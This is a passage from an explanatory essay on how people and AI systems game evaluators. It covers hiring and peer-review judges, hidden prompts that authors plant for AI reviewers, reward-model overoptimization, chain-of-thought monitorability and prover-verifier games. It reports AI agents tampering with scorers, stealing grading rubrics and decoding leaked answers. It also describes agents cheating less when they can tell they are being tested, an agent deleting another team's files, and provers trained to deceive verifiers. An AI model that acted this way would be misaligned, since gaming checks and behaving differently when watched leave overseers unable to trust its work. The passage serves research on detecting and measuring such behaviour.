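*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were in wide use. Each model tested wrote a new opening summary for every CV, based on the rest of the document. The model was then shown its own summary and the person's in random order, and chose one as the stronger.

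Xu and colleagues measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the person's. After they adjusted for features of the writing such as length, tone and vocabulary, this gap was 67 to 82 percentage points for the larger models. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points is equivalent to choosing its own summary 91 times out of 100. Two smaller models had gaps of 28 and about 12 points, so the more capable judges in this comparison were more biased.

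Part of the gap could still come from AI summaries being better in ways the adjustment missed. To check, the researchers asked people to compare some of the pairs without telling them the source of each summary. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries even where people preferred the human one. Only three people judged each kind of comparison, with 30 pairs apiece, so this is supporting evidence rather than a precise estimate.

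In a simulated shortlist, five candidates each appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with the model's, and competed for four places. The AI versions were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the list, depending on the occupation, with some of the largest gaps in sales and accounting. Both versions described the same person, so this is gaming by the definition used here, even if the applicant only wanted help with the wording. The advantage would disappear if every applicant used AI, but until then anyone who wrote their own summary would be behind.

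Models preferred their own summaries less strongly and less consistently when comparing them with another model's. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. GPT-4o may be responding to a polished style that many models share, in which case applicants wouldn't need to find out which model the employer uses.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary reduced its gap from 82 to 61 points. Letting it vote alongside two small models reduced the gap to 30. But replacing the small models with coin tosses would alone have cut the gap to 41, so an employer's panel could be less biased mainly because its votes are more random.

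### What a better reader still can't check

A model could interpret every sentence of a paper correctly and still lack the information to tell whether the results are real. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI in scientific peer review, describes a study called BadScientist in which AI agents wrote papers reporting experiments that nobody had run. AI reviewers gave some of them favourable assessments. A more careful reader might catch an inconsistent number, but a consistent fabrication reads the same as an honest result, and a reviewer would need the data or a repeat of the experiment to detect it.

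The survey also cites research in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI-review scores by 0.45 points on average. Some of the gain could be real improvement, since a clearer paper is more useful to readers. Researchers could separate clarity from gaming by asking scientists whether they understood the rewritten papers better.

Language models can also be gamed in a way that feature-based programs could not, because they follow instructions. Some researchers hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) found 18 such papers in July 2025 on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before publication. Controlled studies cited in the survey found that hidden instructions can raise AI reviewers' ratings.

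Eighteen is very few for a site that receives thousands of papers a week, but it's a minimum because the search relied on particular phrases. The search found no cases in published, peer-reviewed papers, though authors could have removed the instructions before publication. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, declared in 2025 that hiding instructions to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct. Publishers differ on whether reviewers may use AI at all. Elsevier prohibits it, although hidden instructions could still reach an AI if reviewers ignore the ban. Springer Nature allows limited use if the reviewer discloses it.

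More capable evaluators therefore make crude tricks less useful, but people still have other ways to raise a score without improving the work. The alternative is to make it harder to know what the evaluator scores highly.

### The case for hiding the criteria

Students who don't know what an exam will ask have to study the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace this argument to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who applied it to civil service tests in 1830. They formalise it by extending Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers who divide their effort between tasks.

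Suppose a call-centre agent has ten hours to divide between courtesy and accuracy. If the employer pays £5 for each hour on either, she earns £50 however she divides her time, so she may as well spend it all on the task she finds easier. The employer can't correct for this without knowing which task that is. Now suppose the employer tosses a coin to decide which task to pay for, keeps the result secret until the work is finished, and then pays £10 an hour for that task and nothing for the other. Spending all ten hours on courtesy would earn her either £100 or nothing. Spending five hours on each guarantees £50, so she'll split her time if she dislikes risk.

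Workers who dislike the risk will want higher pay in return. Ederer and colleagues found that secrecy is never the best choice if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't averse enough to risk, or if the employer has too little need for balance between the tasks. Secrecy works well, for example, when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

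This supports secrecy only in a narrow case. The employer can measure both courtesy and accuracy, and the agent knows that the employer may reward either, but not how much each will count. Hiding the weights wouldn't protect a quality that the employer can't measure. The model also doesn't describe a TikTok creator who doesn't know which words matter, or whether any do.

Outside the model, evaluators also have to keep their rules secret over time. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) notes that campaigners had already collected data from the German public to reverse-engineer the credit score calculated by the company SCHUFA. Coaches of Pearson's test candidates noticed when an old template stopped working.

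People who can't work out the criteria may still not respond with honest effort. Rahman's freelancers reacted to an opaque rating partly by avoiding new clients. *From Opacity to Transparency*, which reports eight studies of recruitment and similar evaluations, found that interviewees felt more stress and presented themselves more deceptively when evaluated by AI than by people. Making the AI evaluation more transparent brought stress and deception close to their levels under human evaluation. If transparency mainly helped people cheat, we'd expect it to increase deception.

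### How secrecy can harm the evaluator

Ghalme and colleagues showed that keeping the rule secret can also make the evaluator less accurate. They define the "price of opacity" as the evaluator's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. If this difference is positive, publishing the rule would make the evaluator more accurate.

The earlier pass-mark example shows how this can happen. A public mark of 70 correctly passed everyone with an honest score above 60, because nobody would work for more than 10 extra points. Suppose the designer keeps the mark secret and people guess 68. A woman with an honest score of 62 raises her score to 68, stops there and fails. Every other qualified person who starts below 70 also fails. If qualified people's honest scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100, a quarter of them fail because they guessed two points too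 low.

A guess of 72 would do less damage. People between 60 and 62 would give up because they'd think passing would take too much effort, while the others would pass after doing more work than they needed to.

Secrecy can also help. Unqualified people could pass the naive mark of 60, which was set without allowing for gaming, because it was public. If it were secret and everyone guessed 58, the unqualified would raise their scores only to 58 and fail, while the qualified would pass without doing anything. So secrecy may help when a pass mark ignores gaming but do harm when the mark already allows for it. An employer that raises its pass mark to offset coaching therefore has a particular reason to publish it.

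Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper to estimate how much accuracy a lender loses by keeping its decision rule secret. They simulated applicants who inferred the rule from a sample of the lender's past decisions and then changed their applications. When applicants saw few decisions, secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. The loss was still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions, far more than any real borrower could expect to see. With small samples, the lender rejected about half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved under a public rule.

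The researchers also let applicants learn from their contacts in Prosper's social network. One simulated applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but most of her contacts had been refused. She drew the wrong conclusion, altered her application and was refused too. People with few contacts can lose out in the same way. These figures depend on how the simulated applicants behaved, and the simulation judged creditworthiness by Prosper's own risk scores, not by whether people repaid.

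Later theoretical papers favour telling people only part of how they will be evaluated. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that releasing some information can help qualified people pass without telling unqualified people enough to pass too. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, consider an evaluator that announces several possible rules and privately commits to one. A firm might say that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates who are already good at both are prepared either way, while those who are good at only one must decide whether learning the other is worth the effort.

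In Hikri and Rosenfeld's model, people make an effort only if it ensures they pass under every announced rule. The right amount of ambiguity about which rule applies can make the evaluator more accurate than it would be if nobody adapted. But adding alternatives to any given rule can increase, but never reduce, the effort qualified people need to be sure of passing. The model therefore includes a regulator who limits how much ambiguity the evaluator may create.

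Partial information can also affect fairness in odd ways. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) found that people who take a vague description of the criteria at face value may waste effort on changes that don't help. Those who can change their applications most easily can lose the most, because they make more of these changes.

### What the law requires evaluators to disclose

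Disclosure law mostly requires evaluators to publish much less than the full rules in these models. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes or decide who gets into a school as high-risk (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*). The Act also classes many systems for recruiting and monitoring workers as high-risk. Organisations that use high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people they are doing so. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither duty requires the organisation to publish its weights or pass marks.

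Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses such as exams and hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. At least ten business days before using such a tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which job qualifications and characteristics it will assess. The employer also needs an independent bias audit from the past year and must publish a summary of the results.

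Telling applicants which characteristics the software assesses may matter more than telling them that software is involved. Goergen and colleagues' participants knew only that an algorithm would judge them, and they relied on their assumptions about what algorithms value. An employer that says only "AI will assess your application" could therefore cause the distortion it wants to avoid. If it added that the software assesses teamwork, some people would be tempted to exaggerate theirs, but they would at least be describing a quality the employer wants to know about.

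The bias audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes, races or ethnicities. A tool that favoured AI-written CVs equally in every group would pass. Xu and colleagues suggest that auditors also measure whether a hiring model prefers its own writing.

### Human audits and mixed panels

A human audit can check what the software misses, such as whether an agent's advice was correct, and it can do this with a sample of calls. If the software misjudges 5 percent of calls, an auditor who listens to 60 chosen at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake. To estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, the auditor would need about 460 calls, or 77 hours of listening at ten minutes each.

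Audits can also change how people work. In the small model of effort, the agent went back to checking her advice when the reward for careful work rose from 1 to 1.5. An employer could provide the extra 0.5 by auditing one call in twenty and paying 10 for each unit of careful work in the calls it audits. As with the coin toss, the agent has to know the criterion and that somebody may check her advice, but not which calls they will choose. If she dislikes risk, the employer could audit more calls and pay less per unit.

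Schools sometimes pay for far more human reading than this. In Estonia's national school-leaving exam, two experts grade each essay, and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30 percent. Karjus and colleagues report that 8.5 percent of the 7,672 essays needed a third reading in 2024. Replacing the second expert with software would save nearly half of the roughly 16,000 total readings. In the researchers' trials on two sets of practice exams, automated scores tended to fall within the range of the human ones.

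Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. Of 96 appeals in Estonia that year, 60 percent led to a higher score, though students presumably appealed when they thought their scores were too low. Karjus and colleagues recommend using software to support graders, with people still responsible for the final score.

That arrangement works only if people keep using their own judgement. In an experiment in *From Opacity to Transparency*, evaluators who could see AI scores for job interviews anchored on them and discounted their own impressions, even though the scores did not distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones. An employer in this position pays a human evaluator for something close to a copy of the AI's score. The employer could avoid the anchoring at little extra cost by having the person score the interview before seeing the AI's score, as ETS did when it used e-rater to check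 a human grade.

Goergen and colleagues found that candidates may keep adapting to the AI even when a human makes the final decision. That makes sense if the AI screens applications before any person reads them. An employer could estimate how many good candidates the AI turns away by also sending a few randomly chosen rejected applications to the human panel.

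## AI systems that are scored by other AI systems

AI companies use AI evaluators on AI workers as well as on people. During training, a reward model may score a very large number of a new model's answers, and an LLM judge may later compare the finished model with its rivals. Nothing in the argument about unread quality requires the worker to be a person. Suppose a law firm trains one model to answer emails about probate, using scores from another:

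1. The evaluator reads only part of what makes an email good. It can tell whether the email is clear and polite, but perhaps not whether the advice suits this client.
2. Training steers the model toward that part, so the model doesn't need to know or guess what it is.
3. The score determines how training changes the model, and the model could write the same email in countless ways.
4. Changes that raise the score come at the expense of the rest.

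If all four hold, the emails will contain worse advice than if the firm had never trained on the score.

### What AI judges over-reward

A worker can gain little from a judge's random mistakes but can exploit features that the judge consistently overvalues. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict which answer people will prefer. They exaggerated one feature of an answer at a time, such as its length, use of lists or jargon, and found that the models chose the exaggerated version more than 60 percent of the time. On average, the features they studied had a slightly negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36).

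Sounding confident also helps an answer score well. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges including GPT-4o gave lower scores to answers that included expressions of certainty or doubt, especially doubt. An email reading "I think the deadline is in June, but please check" could therefore score lower than one that flatly states the wrong month.

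These biases depend on the judge and the task. In Mathew and colleagues' study, GPT and Llama models graded long essays more harshly than people did. But a preference for AI-written text has appeared in several settings, including the CVs that Xu and colleagues studied.

AI models also tend to agree with each other about which research ideas are good. *TIGER* (2026) describes a system that learns a researcher's preferences and generates ideas to match. Its developers collected choices between ideas from three AI models and two human researchers. They trained a separate reward model on each one's choices and tested how well it predicted the others' choices, where guessing would be right half the time.

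| Reward model trained on the choices of | Accuracy on the other AI models' choices | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model | 76–91% | 46–67% |
| A human researcher | 60–72% | 75% (the other researcher) |

Reward models trained on each person's own choices predicted them 77 and 80 percent of the time, so the human choices weren't simply erratic. Two people are too few to represent researchers in general, but the pattern fits other evidence. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) asked models to choose what a project should do next, and found signs that models share some preferences that differ from those of the project's human authors. The paper doesn't treat the human authors' choices as correct, so a shared preference isn't necessarily a shared mistake, but it does make a second AI judge a weak check on the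 first.

A worker can write more to please a judge that favors longer answers, but it can't exploit a judge's bias toward the first or second answer unless it controls the order. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that many models change their answer when the same two candidates appear in the opposite order. It therefore asks each question in both orders and counts only answers that are right both times. A judge that always picks the first candidate would score zero under this rule, though it would average 50 percent if each order were scored separately.

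### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are hard to evaluate because much of their merit becomes clear only after somebody does the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two at least two points apart.

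The researchers' choices matched other researchers' scores an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched those scores 60 percent of the time, and the worst about 41 percent. On 92 pairs, random guessing has a 95 percent chance of scoring between roughly 40 and 60 percent, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing.

Baig and colleagues traced part of the problem to the models' focus on how well each proposal answered the question that Opus 4.6 had written it for. The rubric told judges not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, which implies that it was right on about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. An AI worker trained on such a judge's scores could raise its own score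 by echoing the question, much as Pearson's candidates reuse a question's wording.

The test may understate what AI judges can do. Opus 4.6 graded and filtered the proposals before any researcher saw them, which probably removed many that a model would easily recognise as weak. The human standard is also uncertain. The researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before their discussions, so the 77 percent applies to the clearer cases. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and had no web search.

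Models do much better when they get feedback. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research problems while another AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). A judge reading a proposal has only the text, with no failed experiment to expose a bad idea. *rTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness when agents judged experiments they had proposed themselves. Their forecasts of the outcomes beat a simple base rate, but their reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage over the same model acting only as a judge.

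The first premise therefore holds for AI judges of research, though for a different reason than with e-rater. The judge has the whole proposal but not the result of the experiment.

### Training in place of guessing

Reinforcement learning automates the trial and error that Pearson's candidates go through when they retake the test. The model writes several answers to each task, the evaluator scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely.

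Suppose 1 percent of the probate emails end with a bulleted summary, the evaluator gives those emails higher scores, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a summary by 1.5. After ten rounds about 37 percent of the emails will have one, and after twenty about 97 percent. This can happen even if the model has no beliefs about the evaluator and nobody intends it. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that developers must design training tasks carefully to keep models from learning unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, the AI version of gaming.

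Training can only reinforce what a model sometimes does. If the model never ended an email with a summary, training could not make those endings more common. So the room to adjust in the third premise depends on how varied the model's attempts are, and a more capable model can attempt more things.

The effect may also spread beyond the tasks that the evaluator scored. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used 8,993 tasks to study whether models that learn to cheat when little is at stake also cheat when the stakes are higher, and reports that they do. An employer has a similar worry that a call-centre agent who learns on easy calls that nobody checks the advice will also be careless on harder ones.

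Some models also look for the evaluator's criteria while they work. Unlike job applicants, who have to guess what the software scores, an agent can do this if it has access to the computer that runs its test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at tasks in an early version of a programming benchmark. Its methods included elaborate efforts to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. On another test, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

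### When a higher score means worse work

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can raise a score before quality falls. Asking people to grade every answer would have cost too much, so the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then either selected the answers those models scored highly or trained a model to produce such answers. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

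The simplest way to apply this pressure is best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score, R, followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones. The number α reflects how well the score tracks quality at the start, and β how quickly that breaks down. For best-of-n, d² is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, the curve looks like this:

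| Distance d | Roughly the best of | Gain in quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 answer | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 answers | 0.375 |
| 1 | 6 answers | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 25 answers | 0.375 |
| 2 | 147 answers | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 answers | −0.625 |

The slope of the curve is 1 − d, so quality peaks at d = 1. Keeping the highest-scoring of six answers improves quality a great deal, but keeping the highest-scoring of 147 is no better than picking one at random. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would see steady progress.

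In the earlier model of effort, the readable and unreadable parts help each other at first and compete later. Early on, most answers that score higher are better. Once selection has used up those improvements, it increasingly picks answers that the evaluator overrates. The fourth premise therefore holds only under heavy optimisation, at least in this experiment. Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak.

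Rafailov and colleagues (2024) reported a similar decline in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) showed that combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the models can share the same errors. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people with limited time judge answers from before and after training on human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct.

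It's harder to tell how much damage this does in current models. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with papers that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. In a blind review, experts judged the AI proposals closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. The fourth premise predicts this pattern, but presentation may simply be easier to learn. The comparison also favours the papers, since researchers tend to publish ideas that worked.

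Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. High scores evidently don't measure everything an employer cares about. To show that training for higher scores made the work worse, researchers would need to compare versions of one model trained for different lengths of time on the same evaluator, and have experts grade their work without seeing the scores.

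### How often AI agents cheat

Some AI models cheat far more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives further results.

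| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All these models had the same opportunities to cheat, so opportunity doesn't determine how often a model cheats. Among Google's three models alone, the rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Developers can evidently do a lot to reduce gaming, although the table doesn't show whether better evaluators, different training or something else made the difference.

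A model that rarely cheats on a test may cheat more often in ordinary work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added a sentence to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Goergen and colleagues studied the same kind of reactivity in people, but the effect in Fable 5.2 is much larger. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used only one environment. If the result holds more widely, tests that a model can recognise will understate how often it cheats.

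The ranking can also change with the test. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same rate, but on peralice's unfinished benchmark Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's table, yet the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers it prone to reward hacking and very good at pursuing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. His view is an impression from use, but it is compatible with Gray Swan's result, because an agent can leave the scorer alone and still produce work that suits an AI judge better than it suits the user.

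Many of these tests use simple programs to check the work. In cybersecurity tests, for example, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text, and the program checks only whether the string is right. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 such tasks in *Every Model Cheats*. The models passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1 percent of the time.

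A language model that reads the whole record of an agent's run can catch much of its cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code. An LLM judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. AI judges therefore seem much better at spotting a rigged answer than at telling which of two honest proposals is more promising.

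### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Evidence about essay writers or warehouse workers doesn't automatically transfer to AI workers, partly because AI workers get far more trials. A trick that turns up once in 10,000 answers will probably never occur to a candidate who takes Pearson's test five times, but it will turn up about 100 times in a training run that scores a million answers. This makes the second and third premises stronger for models than for people. Developers also have more chances to notice the trick, if they look at the answers as well as the scores.

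People also bring professional norms from outside the job. BT's older adviser kept listening to customers although his targets discouraged it. Models absorb descriptions of good professional conduct from the text they learn from, but they have no career or colleagues beyond their training, and further training can weaken whatever norms they start with. This removes a source of resistance, which supports the argument. However, a developer who finds a way to instil a norm can give it to every copy of the model at once, which counts against it.

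Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in a stricter version of the prompt listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent under the strictest prompt. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the anti-cheating prompts. Models also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

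Developers often train the AI judge and the AI worker on much of the same text, and sometimes build both from the same model. This matters because a judge is less likely to catch a mistake it would make itself. Suppose two judges each miss 20 percent of bad proposals. If their errors are independent, only 4 percent will get past both, but if they miss the same proposals, 20 percent still will. Human examiners share training too, but *TIGER* suggests that AI models have more in common with each other than with the people they stand in for.

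Researchers can also repeat an experiment on a model almost exactly. A job applicant who has answered once for an AI remembers it when answering for a person, whereas researchers can run the same model from the same starting point with and without one sentence in the prompt. This makes gaming far easier to measure, though no less likely. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) takes advantage of this by planting detectable shortcuts in programming tasks, so that software can identify the cheating without a person or an LLM judge. Repetition helps less if the model can detect that it is being tested, because every repeat will then show the same good behaviour.

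Finally, developers can record everything that happens inside a model as it works, which no employer can do with a support agent. This could weaken the first premise, because an evaluator might detect a shortcut in the model's internal activity even when the answer looks fine. Researchers can interpret only some of that activity, so for now it adds evidence about what a model is doing but can't settle the question. If a developer trained the model to get better readings from such a detector, the model could learn to game the detector too. Training on a model's written reasoning carries the same risk.

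## Readable reasoning in AI systems and whether it is faithful

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Essay graders never had a comparable record to read. An evaluator that reads the reasoning as well as the answer may find a plan to cheat stated plainly, which would weaken the premise that evaluators read only part of the work. But the model produces the reasoning too, so training can reshape it like any other text the model writes.

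### Legible, faithful and monitorable

Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow it, faithful if it states what produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. Reasoning can have any of these properties without the others.

Suppose a law firm asks an AI agent to repair a program that calculates probate deadlines. The agent copies the dates that the firm's tests expect into the program, which now passes the tests but is still broken. If the agent records this plan in its own shorthand, the reasoning is faithful but not legible to a person, though another model might be able to decode it. If the agent instead writes a clear account of correcting a leap-year error, a person can follow the reasoning, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't describe how the agent made the tests pass.

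Reasoning can also be clear and true and still not help a monitor. The agent might write, "The dates in the archive folder are right, so I'll use those." If the firm had told the agent to stay out of that folder, a reader who doesn't know this will see nothing wrong. A monitor can still get useful evidence from an account that is incomplete or partly false. If the invented leap-year story also mentions opening the test file, that is reason enough to look at the code.

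*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may omit the information needed to predict what the model will do, the information may be present but hard to understand, or it may be clear and the monitor may still predict wrongly. The paper treats omission as the most serious failure, because a better monitor can't recover information that isn't there.

Developers can measure some properties of a model's reasoning with little effort. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes giving a capable language model a standard prompt and having it rate reasoning for legibility and for coverage, which is roughly whether the reasoning includes the steps needed to reach the answer. Neither rating tests faithfulness, since a clear and complete explanation could rate well on both without reflecting how the model reached its answer.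 To test faithfulness, researchers have to change something, such as by adding a hint to the prompt, and see what happens. If the model's answer changes to match the hint but its reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out part of what produced the answer.

### Training a model against a weaker checker

In 2021, Anil and co-authors proposed the prover-verifier game, in which one model learns to give answers that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to school mathematics at OpenAI, using models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted a verifier that accepts the correct solutions of an honest prover and rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover that is trying to fool it. The training went like this:

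1. The prover, a large model, writes many solutions to problems whose answers the researchers already know. Some contain mistakes.
2. The verifier, built with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
3. The prover trains in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
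4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples and begin another round, restarting both models from their original state. The verifier has now seen the old tricks, so the sneaky prover has to find new ones.

The reward depends on how a solution compares with others that the prover wrote for the same problem. A solution that the verifier scores below the average of the batch always gets −1. A solution above the average gains its lead over the average if it fits the prover's role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Here is how that works for four solutions with an average score of 0.5:

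| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 2 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct but loses points in the helpful role because the verifier rated it unconvincing. This penalty pushes the helpful prover to write solutions that are easy to check.

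OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives examples of what the sneaky prover learned. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round has Shawna's age right, at 9, but gives five times 9 as 36. One from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three. The rest of its arithmetic is correct and leads to an answer of 75, so a reader who checked only the multiplication would miss the error.

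### What the human checkers could follow

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether text that a small model can check is easier for people to check. They gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct.

For comparison, they trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. This is good evidence for the argument that quality falls in the parts of the work a grader doesn't read, because the grader checked only the final answer and the rest of the solution became worse as an explanation.

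After several rounds of the game, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's. The prover also became more accurate at mathematics, but improved only about half as much as the prover trained purely for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. In terms of the small model of effort, readability and accuracy competed, so rewarding one held back the other.

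The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors as training went on. The researchers warn that this test was a pilot with design flaws, but it points to a drawback of the method. Training a model to explain clearly also produces a model skilled at deception, which the developer has to keep out of use.

The verifier's size also mattered. When it was shrunk to a tenth of its size, with one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions, but these were also hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that poor settings caused either result, but they suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. This fits the wider concern about AI judges that make the same errors as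 the models they score.

When the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for a high verifier score, the verifier still became harder to fool over successive rounds. But the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly, in a test that had the same kind of design flaws.

These results all date from 2024 and come from one set of fairly easy problems with known answers. A contractor with an hour might have worked through the solutions that people couldn't follow in 45 seconds. More importantly, the game doesn't test whether a solution describes how the model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that legibility lets a reader verify a solution while ignoring how the prover reasoned. A model could reach the answer 45 by some other route and then write a neat textbook derivation, and the verifier would have no basis for rejecting it.

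### Keeping the working and rewriting the explanation

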